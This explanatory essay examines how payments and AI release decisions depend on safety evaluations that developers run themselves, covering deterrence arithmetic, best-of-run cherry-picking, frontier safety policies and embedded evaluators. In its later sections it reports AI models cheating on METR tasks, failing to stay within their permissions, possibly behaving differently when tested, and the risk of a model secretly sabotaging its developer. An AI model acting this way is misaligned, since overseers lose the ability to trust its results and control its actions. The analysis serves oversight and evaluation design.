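# Tying payments or deployment approvals to safety evaluations the developer runs itself

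## How a developer's own test comes to decide a payment or an approval

Contracts, company policies and laws often make a payment, a licence or a product release depend on the result of a safety test. In many of these arrangements the party that gains from a pass also runs the test, or picks and pays the people who run it. Drug companies sponsor the clinical trials that regulators use to decide whether a drug may go on sale. AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and use the results to help decide whether to release them.

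The developer (or supplier) makes the product. The payer or regulator controls something the developer wants, such as money, a licence or permission to sell. The evaluator runs the test. If the developer designs, carries out or scores the test itself, the test is a self-run evaluation, and whatever depends on the result is the tied reward. An AI company that applies a release rule to its own model fills all three roles. Economists treat such arrangements as principal-agent problems, in which a principal has to reward an agent based on information the agent largely controls.

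Medicine has the best-developed version of this arrangement. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before going further, then uses the data to decide whether it may. A drug firm tests a molecule on animals, then on people, and submits a massive dossier to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so nearly all the evidence comes from the party that wants the approval. According to the paper, the regime depends on three demanding conditions: the regulator can identify the product and the firm, it knows roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and it can see that a trial is under way. Drug trials are visible because a drug needs official investigational status before anyone studies it in the United States, and because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part.

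Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions, since the regulated product is harder to define and the uncertainty about harm is much greater. The visibility of testing matters most here, because a company can run a software test and delete the result without anyone outside knowing.

Payers accept self-run evaluations mostly because the developer can test the product more easily and quickly than an outsider can. The developer holds the unreleased product, which for an AI model includes internal versions and settings that an outsider may never see. It also employs the people who know how to make the product perform. It can test every week during development, while an outsider first has to negotiate access and learn the system. A payer that didn't rely on the developer's results would need something close to a second engineering team.

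An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that could cause harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or going along with requests it should refuse. The pass mark is the score or finding at which the developer gets the payment or approval. A high score passes a test of safeguards, but a low score passes a test of dangerous abilities, so the developer has a reason not to try very hard on the second kind.

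Outsiders can check a self-run evaluation in several ways. An independent evaluation is a new test of the product by someone the developer does not control. An audit is an outside check of the developer's records, methods and claims, with or without new tests. A back-check repeats the measurement for a sample of the results the developer reported. For example, an inspector might remeasure 20 of the 200 results a supplier reported to see whether they were true.

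### When a false pass pays

Suppose a product would fail an honest test, and the developer is deciding whether to report a pass anyway. A pass is worth B. Let p be the chance that anyone audits the report, and d the chance that an audit, once it happens, detects the falsehood. The developer then faces a probability of p × d of losing B and paying a penalty F on top. Its average gain from the false pass is

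(1 − pd) × B − pd × F = B − pd × (B + F),

and this stays above zero unless pd is at least B/(B + F).

If B = $10 million and F = $30 million, the bar for pd is 10/40, or 0.25. If an audit detects only one false pass in five, pd reaches just 0.2 even when an auditor checks every report (p = 1), and a false pass still brings in 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 million on average. The payer then needs a better audit or a penalty of at least $40 million.

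This reasoning goes back at least to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, which Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, credit with starting the literature on how people respond to their perceived chance of detection. The perception matters because an audit programme can't deter developers who have never heard of it. The formula also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk, and a risk-averse one would give up on the false pass somewhat below the bar.

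F includes lost future business as well as fines. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make most of their profit on their newest products, so even a rich firm depends on future approvals and has strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator. F is therefore small for a company with one product and no plans for a second, or for a company so large that the payer cannot do without it. d depends on whether the auditor wants to find anything, and so on who chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers in Gujarat tested this in an experiment.

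There is one assumption here that makes the bar look higher than it often is. The formula compares a false pass with no pass at all. But some developers could fix the product and pass honestly, at a cost k. Honest work then earns B − k, and the developer prefers it as soon as pd × (B + F) is at least k. If the fix costs $2 million, the bar in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Modest audits can therefore keep a capable developer honest while doing nothing about a developer whose product is beyond repair. (Unfortunately the second developer is the one the payer most needs to catch.)

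Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model an agent who can take a costly safety step or skip it. If the agent skips it, harm occurs with some probability, in which case the principal pays nothing. Fallah and Jordan prove that no contract paying the agent a fixed share of the project's yield can secure safety without inspection when the probability of harm is below the cost of the safety step divided by the highest expected yield. For a $1 million step in a project whose highest expected yield is $50 million, that threshold is 2%. Many of the harms people fear from AI systems are rare and severe, so this result suggests that relying on accidents to reveal skipped safety steps is a poor substitute for auditing.

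### Passing without a false statement

So far the developer has lied. It often does not need to, because tests are noisy and a bad product sometimes passes by luck.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless won't run the trial, because a 5% chance of approval is worth only $5 million. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company runs the trial and expects a $40 million profit. With twenty useless drugs for every good one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless, even though nobody has falsified anything. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5% would again make the trial a losing bet for a company with a useless drug. The pass mark should therefore depend on the size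 of the reward, and a test that was strict enough for a small contract may be far too lax for a large one. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a regulator that sets the approval threshold by anticipating which applicants it will attract, and check their model against public data on drug approvals.

In the example, the price of the trial holds the useless drug back. Running a software test again generally costs far less than a second clinical trial, so price is a weaker safeguard for self-run evaluations.

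Suppose the pass mark is 80, the product's true average score is 76, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. To pass, a run must land 1.33 standard deviations above the average, which happens about 9% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the best score, the chance that all ten runs fail is 0.91 to the tenth power, or roughly 38%, so the product passes about 62% of the time. The average best-of-ten score is 80.6, above the pass mark. If the developer reported the mean of the ten runs instead, the product would pass about once in 80,000 attempts.

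The reported score is genuine, so an inspector who goes through the logs of the run that produced it will find nothing wrong, and a penalty for false statements does not apply. A back-check would come out below 80 about nine times in ten, but the developer can truthfully say that scores vary. For the deterrence formula to cover this behaviour, the contract has to require the developer to disclose every run, so that leaving one out becomes a false statement.

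The best-documented AI case involves a leaderboard, not a safety test. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into one score per model, and a top rank brings the developer publicity. The arena's operators run the test, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they let some companies try many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release (43 including the arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks), ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

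To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulation is less reliable, because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

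LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on a variance the researchers chose. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the released model. It adds that a policy it published in March 2024 lets any company test variants privately, and that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error. It also announced that scores for models with more than ten variants in parallel testing would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes come in. The software blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's earlier replies on social media skipped the main point, that companies could cherry-pick the winner and leave the other scores unpublished.

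LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect, at least for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. The remark about margins of error is less convincing, because choosing the best of many results takes advantage of scatter within that margin. A reward tied to a test also usually has no equivalent of the new votes, since the developer passes once, the payer pays, and nobody measures again. A small increase in score can also be enough to reach a fixed pass mark, and the product in the example above was only 4 points short.

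Selecting the best run is one route among several, and the others can be harder to see from outside:

- Choice of tasks. The developer leaves out the questions, languages or conditions in which the product does badly.
- Weak effort to draw out dangerous abilities. If a model manages some dangerous task on 5% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will see it succeed 5% of the time, and a tester who allows ten will see at least one success about 40% of the time. Poor instructions, or leaving out the tools that a real attacker would use, have the same effect. A low score here is a pass.
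- Scoring rules. Somebody decides what counts as a failure, which failures were the fault of the test equipment, and whether to report the average or the worst case.
- A different version. The developer tests one version and releases another. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the public leaderboard matched the one that customers could use.
- Practice on the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of test questions, rose from 23.5% with none to 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and so proves nothing about the live arena. That is fair, but a safety test with a fixed question list looks a good deal more like ArenaHard than like the arena.

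A back-check that repeats the developer's own procedure will miss most of these. If the inspector uses the same easy tasks, half-hearted instructions and lenient scoring, the results will be the same, so d is close to zero however many results the inspector repeats. Catching them requires an independent evaluation with its own tasks, run on the version that customers get.

### Milestones, holdbacks and clawbacks

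Buyers who distrust a test result often spread the payment out. A payable milestone is an event defined in the contract that releases a fixed part of the price when it is completed. A holdback lets the buyer keep part of the price until later evidence is in, and a clawback lets the buyer recover money already paid if the result that justified the payment proves false.

The deterrence formula above assumed that a caught developer loses all of B. Without a clawback, the payer can only withhold what it has not yet paid. Let h be the share of B that the payer still holds when the false pass is discovered. The average gain from a false pass is then B − pd × (hB + F). With the earlier figures and a 20% holdback, the detection probability needed to deter a false pass rises from 0.25 to 10/32, or about 0.31.

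Without the penalty, the gain becomes B × (1 − pd × h), which is above zero for any holdback as long as detection is less than certain. If the payer holds back the entire $10 million and nine in ten false passes are caught, the developer still gains $1 million on average. At worst it receives nothing, which is what it would have received without the false pass. A holdback alone therefore never makes a false pass unprofitable, but it does limit the payer's loss. With a 20% holdback, the payer loses $8 million instead of $10 million when a false pass is caught.

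For that, the developer has to risk ending up worse off than it started. A penalty creates this risk, and so does a deposit that the developer loses if the result turns out false. With a deposit, the payer doesn't have to sue a company that may have gone bankrupt by then. A clawback that only recovers B has the same limit as a full holdback. It works as a penalty when it also takes back payments that the developer honestly earned for earlier milestones.

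The exception is again the developer who could pass honestly at a cost k. In Fallah and Jordan's model, an agent caught faking a pass loses only its payment. That can be enough to deter it, because its alternative is to earn the payment through honest work rather than get nothing. If the payer holds back $2 million until the developer passes and detects half of all false passes, a false pass earns $1 million on average, so the developer will choose any honest fix that costs less than $1 million.

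Milestones raise a further difficulty because a developer who watches the results come in can stop when they happen to look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, ask which payment schedules still work when the developer can do this. In their model, the developer pays an entry cost C and may stop at any time as evidence accumulates. If the principal pays only at the end, the reward can rise and fall with the evidence. If it pays along the way and cannot take money back, the total can never fall, so the developer keeps what it was paid for a lucky streak even if later evidence is weaker.

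Their solution uses a measure of evidence called an e-process. For a bad product, its expected value is at most 1 whatever stopping rule the developer uses, so the product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching evidence level a. A payment of r at level a therefore costs the principal at most r/a on average when the product is bad. The principal sets the payments so that r/a, summed over all milestones, is at most the developer's entry cost C. For example, with an entry cost of $10 million, it could pay $15 million at level 5, another $80 million at level 20 and another $300 million at level 100, because r/a then sums to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A developer with a bad product then cannot profit on average, while one with a good product can still collect the large payments.

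This needs no penalty, but only because C serves the same purpose as a deposit. Paying out on weak evidence at an early milestone uses up the allowance quickly. The guarantee also holds only if the principal sees all the data. It covers a developer who stops testing when the results look good, but not one who runs the whole programme five times and submits only the fifth run.

### Random inspection

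A payer who cannot afford to audit every report must choose which to audit, and much of contract theory favours choosing at random. In a small example from *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024), the payer can gain at most 1/2 without inspection. Inspecting every time, at a cost of 1/10, raises this to 11/20. Inspecting with probability 3/7 raises it to 17/28, about 0.61, because the threat of losing the payment still works and the payer saves more than half the cost of inspecting.

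In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a principal that sees a rough signal of quality and can pay for an inspection to get a second one. In one of their examples, the cheapest contract with a fixed inspection rule costs 6.6, while one that inspects at random 62.5% of the time costs 6.375. If the principal can commit to any inspection probability, there is in general no best contract, because it can always inspect a little less and pay a little more when an inspection turns out well. Taken to the extreme, this leads to an enormous bonus that almost nobody receives. A best contract exists again if the principal may never pay more after an inspection than without one.

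Fallah and Jordan study a principal with too few inspectors to check all its agents. They optimistically assume that an inspection always reveals whether the agent took the safety step (d = 1). In their case study, the agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the principal may spend its whole budget on the cheap ones and leave a large share of the expensive ones uninspected. Agents therefore stand to gain by making themselves expensive to inspect. An AI developer that gives outsiders only slow, narrow or heavily negotiated access makes itself expensive to inspect, even if it doesn't intend to.

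Inspections on a fixed schedule can work better than random ones. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an agent who is also expected to report its own breaches. In that model, the principal gets the most compliance by inspecting on a fixed cycle and suspending inspections while the agent is reporting a problem. This may fit a long relationship with a supplier better than a single test with a single payment.

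The most readily available field evidence comes from fish markets in Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service on a randomised trial across the main markets of central Chile. They varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited, and sent in trained "mystery shoppers" to find out what was really on sale. Predictable inspections were not effective, because vendors hid the hake, or kept it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, when that was legal. Unpredictable visits reduced actual sales by much more. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner and got better at cheating.

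The formula treats p and d as independent, but in the Chilean fish markets they were linked, because d fell as the vendors got used to the inspectors. Although fish markets are very different from AI laboratories, an auditor who asks the same developer the same questions every quarter should expect a similar decline.

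## Release rules that frontier AI companies apply to their own models

When an AI company applies a release rule to its own model, the reward for passing the safety evaluation is the release and the sales that follow. There is no outside payer to order an audit, so the company mostly determines p in the deterrence formula.

Many companies that build the most capable models publish their rules in a document called a frontier safety policy. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them, although parts now overlap with legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California law and the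 EU's code of practice for AI, but it still described its older safety policy as the foundation.

### From a danger threshold to a release

A frontier safety policy starts with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model a severe risk. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of ability, including biology and chemistry, and classes models as High or Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that help with major cyberattacks enough that the additional expected harm is severe.

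Nobody can measure harm in the world before a release. The company therefore has to choose tests that stand in for it, and decide which result is too close to the threshold. Google describes this part in detail, and a new model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Before the first release outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" built around particular threats. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that people would probably combine it with.
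2. Google compares the results with an alert threshold. This leaves a safety buffer, so that the alarm should go off before a model can reach the dangerous level between two assessments.
3. If the model has reached no danger threshold, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it has set off the alert, staff work out how close it is to the dangerous level, with outside experts "as needed", and write a response plan.
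4. For a model at the dangerous level, the team adds safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, and tests how easily someone could get round them. It then writes up the remaining risk, together with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.
5. An internal body reviews the write-up. Google releases the model only if that body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

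When it releases a model, a company usually also publishes a system card, a report that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Readers see the tests that the company chose to run and describe.

Anthropic used to require fixed sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and a model that crossed a threshold needed the next set. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has asked for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

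The main product of the new system is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, covering all the models it has released. A new model needs its own risk analysis at release only if Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally receive the report after the two officers approve it.

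Anthropic's policy offers some protection against bad internal decisions. The company promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them raising safety concerns in public. About once a year it also commissions an outside review. That review is an audit in the terms used here, but a narrow one, because it covers whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedure but not whether its conclusions were right.

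Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the Trust requests one, or if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions.

Google's framework doesn't name the people who decide whether to release a model. It refers to "the appropriate governance function", and its one-paragraph governance section says that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's lower warning levels and stricter security standard, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. The framework doesn't show whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for its sales.

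### Going ahead with a condition unmet

All three companies allow themselves to proceed when a rival has already released something dangerous. OpenAI added its provision in April 2025. It may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's is just as capable and has few safeguards.

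Anthropic changed its rule the most. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow those recommendations unilaterally. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

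Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, because the risk to the public depends on what every developer releases. But each company has to judge its rivals' models and safeguards from outside, when a lenient judgement lets it release its own model.

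The clauses can also reinforce one another. Suppose Google releases a risky model and OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response. Google can then count OpenAI's model among those already available when it assesses its next release. The total risk keeps rising, even though each step seems to add little to the existing risk.

If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain what Anthropic knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its reasoning. These requirements are the most concrete of the three companies' safeguards against self-serving comparisons, although the board and the Trust still review an analysis that Anthropic prepared.

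Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until its safety argument is strong enough or it loses its lead. The second is when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice with the company.

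Google has several further routes:

- Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk.
- The conditions on safeguards against misuse apply to external releases only, so Google can keep using and developing the model internally.
- A model can fall short of the recommended security level if Google "otherwise" judges its protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.
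- A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if it has meaningfully greater abilities and Google believes that these could undermine the earlier justification for release.
- If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, Google may respond by moving the alert threshold.

Most of these have a legitimate use. An alarm that goes off too early needs recalibrating, and a full assessment of every minor update would waste effort. But they all let someone inside the company decide that a condition doesn't apply, and outsiders can do little to check whether that person was right.

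The remaining option is to change the policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind had published four since May 2024. Many of the changes are sensible corrections, but others remove a promise shortly before it would take effect. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered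 detailed warning-sign tests, which were still missing.

A company that breaks its own policy risks embarrassment, angry employees and perhaps the loss of some customers, so the penalty F in the deterrence formula is small. It is smaller still if the company amends the policy first, because then it hasn't broken it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic's policy rests on trust, because the company can change it at any time, and that readers should treat it as a plan of action. But he credits the policy with regular Risk Reports and points at which senior people can veto a big advance in capability.

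### How much rests on judgement

Early versions of Anthropic's policy set more numerical requirements. They required the company to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, to test every three months, and to keep a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the point of danger. Anthropic dropped or loosened these requirements in October 2024. It argued that particular methods go out of date quickly, that frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

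The policy's numbers had at least made lapses visible. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It also reported that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. This last lapse is the most important because leaving out such techniques makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that the gaps had caused little risk. It deserves some credit for publishing them, because no outsider had the records needed to find them.

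xAI, the company behind the Grok models, took the opposite approach on one question and set a numerical limit on how dishonest a model may be in a benchmark test. Outsiders can compare a published score with a published limit, which they cannot do with a "strong argument". A fixed number has its own weakness, however. The company can train towards it, or repeat a noisy test until a run lands on the right side.

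Even an outside tester with no product to sell can struggle to summarise a model's abilities in one number. METR uses a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. METR got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a lower result than counting it as success.

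The shortest of these is about a day and a half of work and the longest is nearly seven working weeks, a more than twentyfold difference caused by the scoring rule alone. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it reported all three. A developer with a release at stake could have picked one scoring rule, defended it reasonably, and published a single number. Depending on the rule, a threshold of, say, 40 hours would then have been either well above or far below that number.

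#### Ruling out automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged, though, that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When test results are no longer clear, a company that wants to release a model has to rely on the judgement of its own staff.

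Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report, on how a model might secretly work against the company, for every new frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold didn't require it. Publishing the report reduces the damage if that judgement was wrong, at least for the risk of sabotage.

The threshold has also changed. Under the July 2026 text, a model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress reaches double both the pace it would have had without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace seen without that help, and automation is a plausible main cause.

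In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that pace, two normal years of progress happen in one year, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Applying this rule requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The July revision resolved one hard case permissively. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its earlier pace and AI tools restore the earlier pace, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed, even though the tools have doubled the speed of research. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. This reasoning is defensible, but it means that a company's research can come to depend heavily on AI without triggering the rule.

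In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole process of developing such a weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification that follows the real danger more closely. But the new threshold seems harder for a model to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace its best specialist.

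A flexible threshold can still produce a result the company does not want. In November 2026, just before Anthropic's stock market listing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the company had activated part of its policy. It also reported that Anthropic had changed its filing with the US securities regulator to say that it "has met", rather than "may imminently meet", its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. These details need caution because Techkoll is a Swedish site whose articles an AI writes and an editor reviews, and it relied on the Financial Times for the first claim and an organisation for research administration for the second.

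If the report is right, Anthropic made the announcement in a filing that could expose it to legal liability if it misled investors. That makes the statement closer to an attestation than anything in a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic also has some incentive to make the statement, since an investor may well read "has met" as good news. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned against the company's course, accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to potential investors as its competitive advantage.

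#### Arguments in place of scores

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for safety where no test can settle the matter. One of its central claims is that severe, hidden misalignment, meaning that a model consistently pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is "very unlikely" in the models covered. That claim rests on four others, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Independent pieces of evidence can together justify more confidence than any one of them alone, so the stronger overall rating can be reasonable. How much more confidence they justify depends on how independent they are, which is itself a matter of judgement. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

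Even when Anthropic sets a measurable safety goal, it judges for itself whether it has met it. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, by January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The bounty results give the comparison an outside reference point, which most safety goals lack. But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and declared the goal met, so a buyer who had promised a payment for this milestone would want somebody else to repeat the comparison.

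The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a similar problem with OpenAI's safeguards. It argues that the 2025 framework is not much of a commitment because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, particularly the one for cybersecurity. However, it finds the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor and praises its attention to misalignment during internal use.

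### When OpenAI's own tests went against it

The best evidence that a company's own evaluation can go against it then came from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. On 1 September it classed the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

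OpenAI took the cautious view and said publicly, weeks before release, that it could not rule out that its model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold, but concluded that the model was below it. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known if it had chosen a more convenient reading of the same tests.

Despite the rating, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later and reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold therefore limited what customers could do with the model, but OpenAI kept most of the reward. Its position resembles that of the developer in the earlier example who can fix the product at a cost k and pass honestly, and who loses little by reporting truthfully. A Critical rating also signals that the model is very capable, so it hurts a company less than a finding that its model is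 unreliable.

OpenAI then made a more expensive decision, shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its permissions in internal tests. The fault was embarrassing and had no marketing value. A link to Techkoll's coverage shows that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so it lost one version and some weeks of sales but kept its place in the market.

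These two decisions are evidence that a company's own tests don't always come out as the company wishes, but they don't show how often the tests do. Outsiders hear about a model that a company holds back, but not about a borderline result that its managers accept. Without knowing how many such results were accepted, they can't work out how strict the company is.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

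One way to learn about borderline results is to put outsiders where the company makes its decisions. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside organisations' staff who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry.

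Anthropic reported its first results on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand that METR black out information in narrowly defined categories. METR may object in public without revealing what it had to remove.

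This should raise d, the chance that an audit detects a problem. Evaluators with internal access can look for tests that a company ran but left out of its system card, and can compare the version it tested with the version it sold. Someone who reads only the system card can't do either. METR is also free to publish, and a damaging report would reach customers, regulators and staff, which adds a penalty where there was almost none. Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

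The evaluators' independence is less certain. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Experts also told Reuters they worried about the companies choosing their own evaluators.

Anthropic's conditions address part of this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators may not hold a stake in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR also prevents its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most obvious difference is that a bank cannot choose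 its examiners or ask them to leave.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the best terms so far, and Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

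In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report, but it would not by itself settle who selects and pays the evaluators.

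## Pentagon agreements that pay AI companies by milestone

In July 2025, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use (CDAO, 2025). The awards gave these companies an outside payer to satisfy, which a company does not have when it decides on its own releases.

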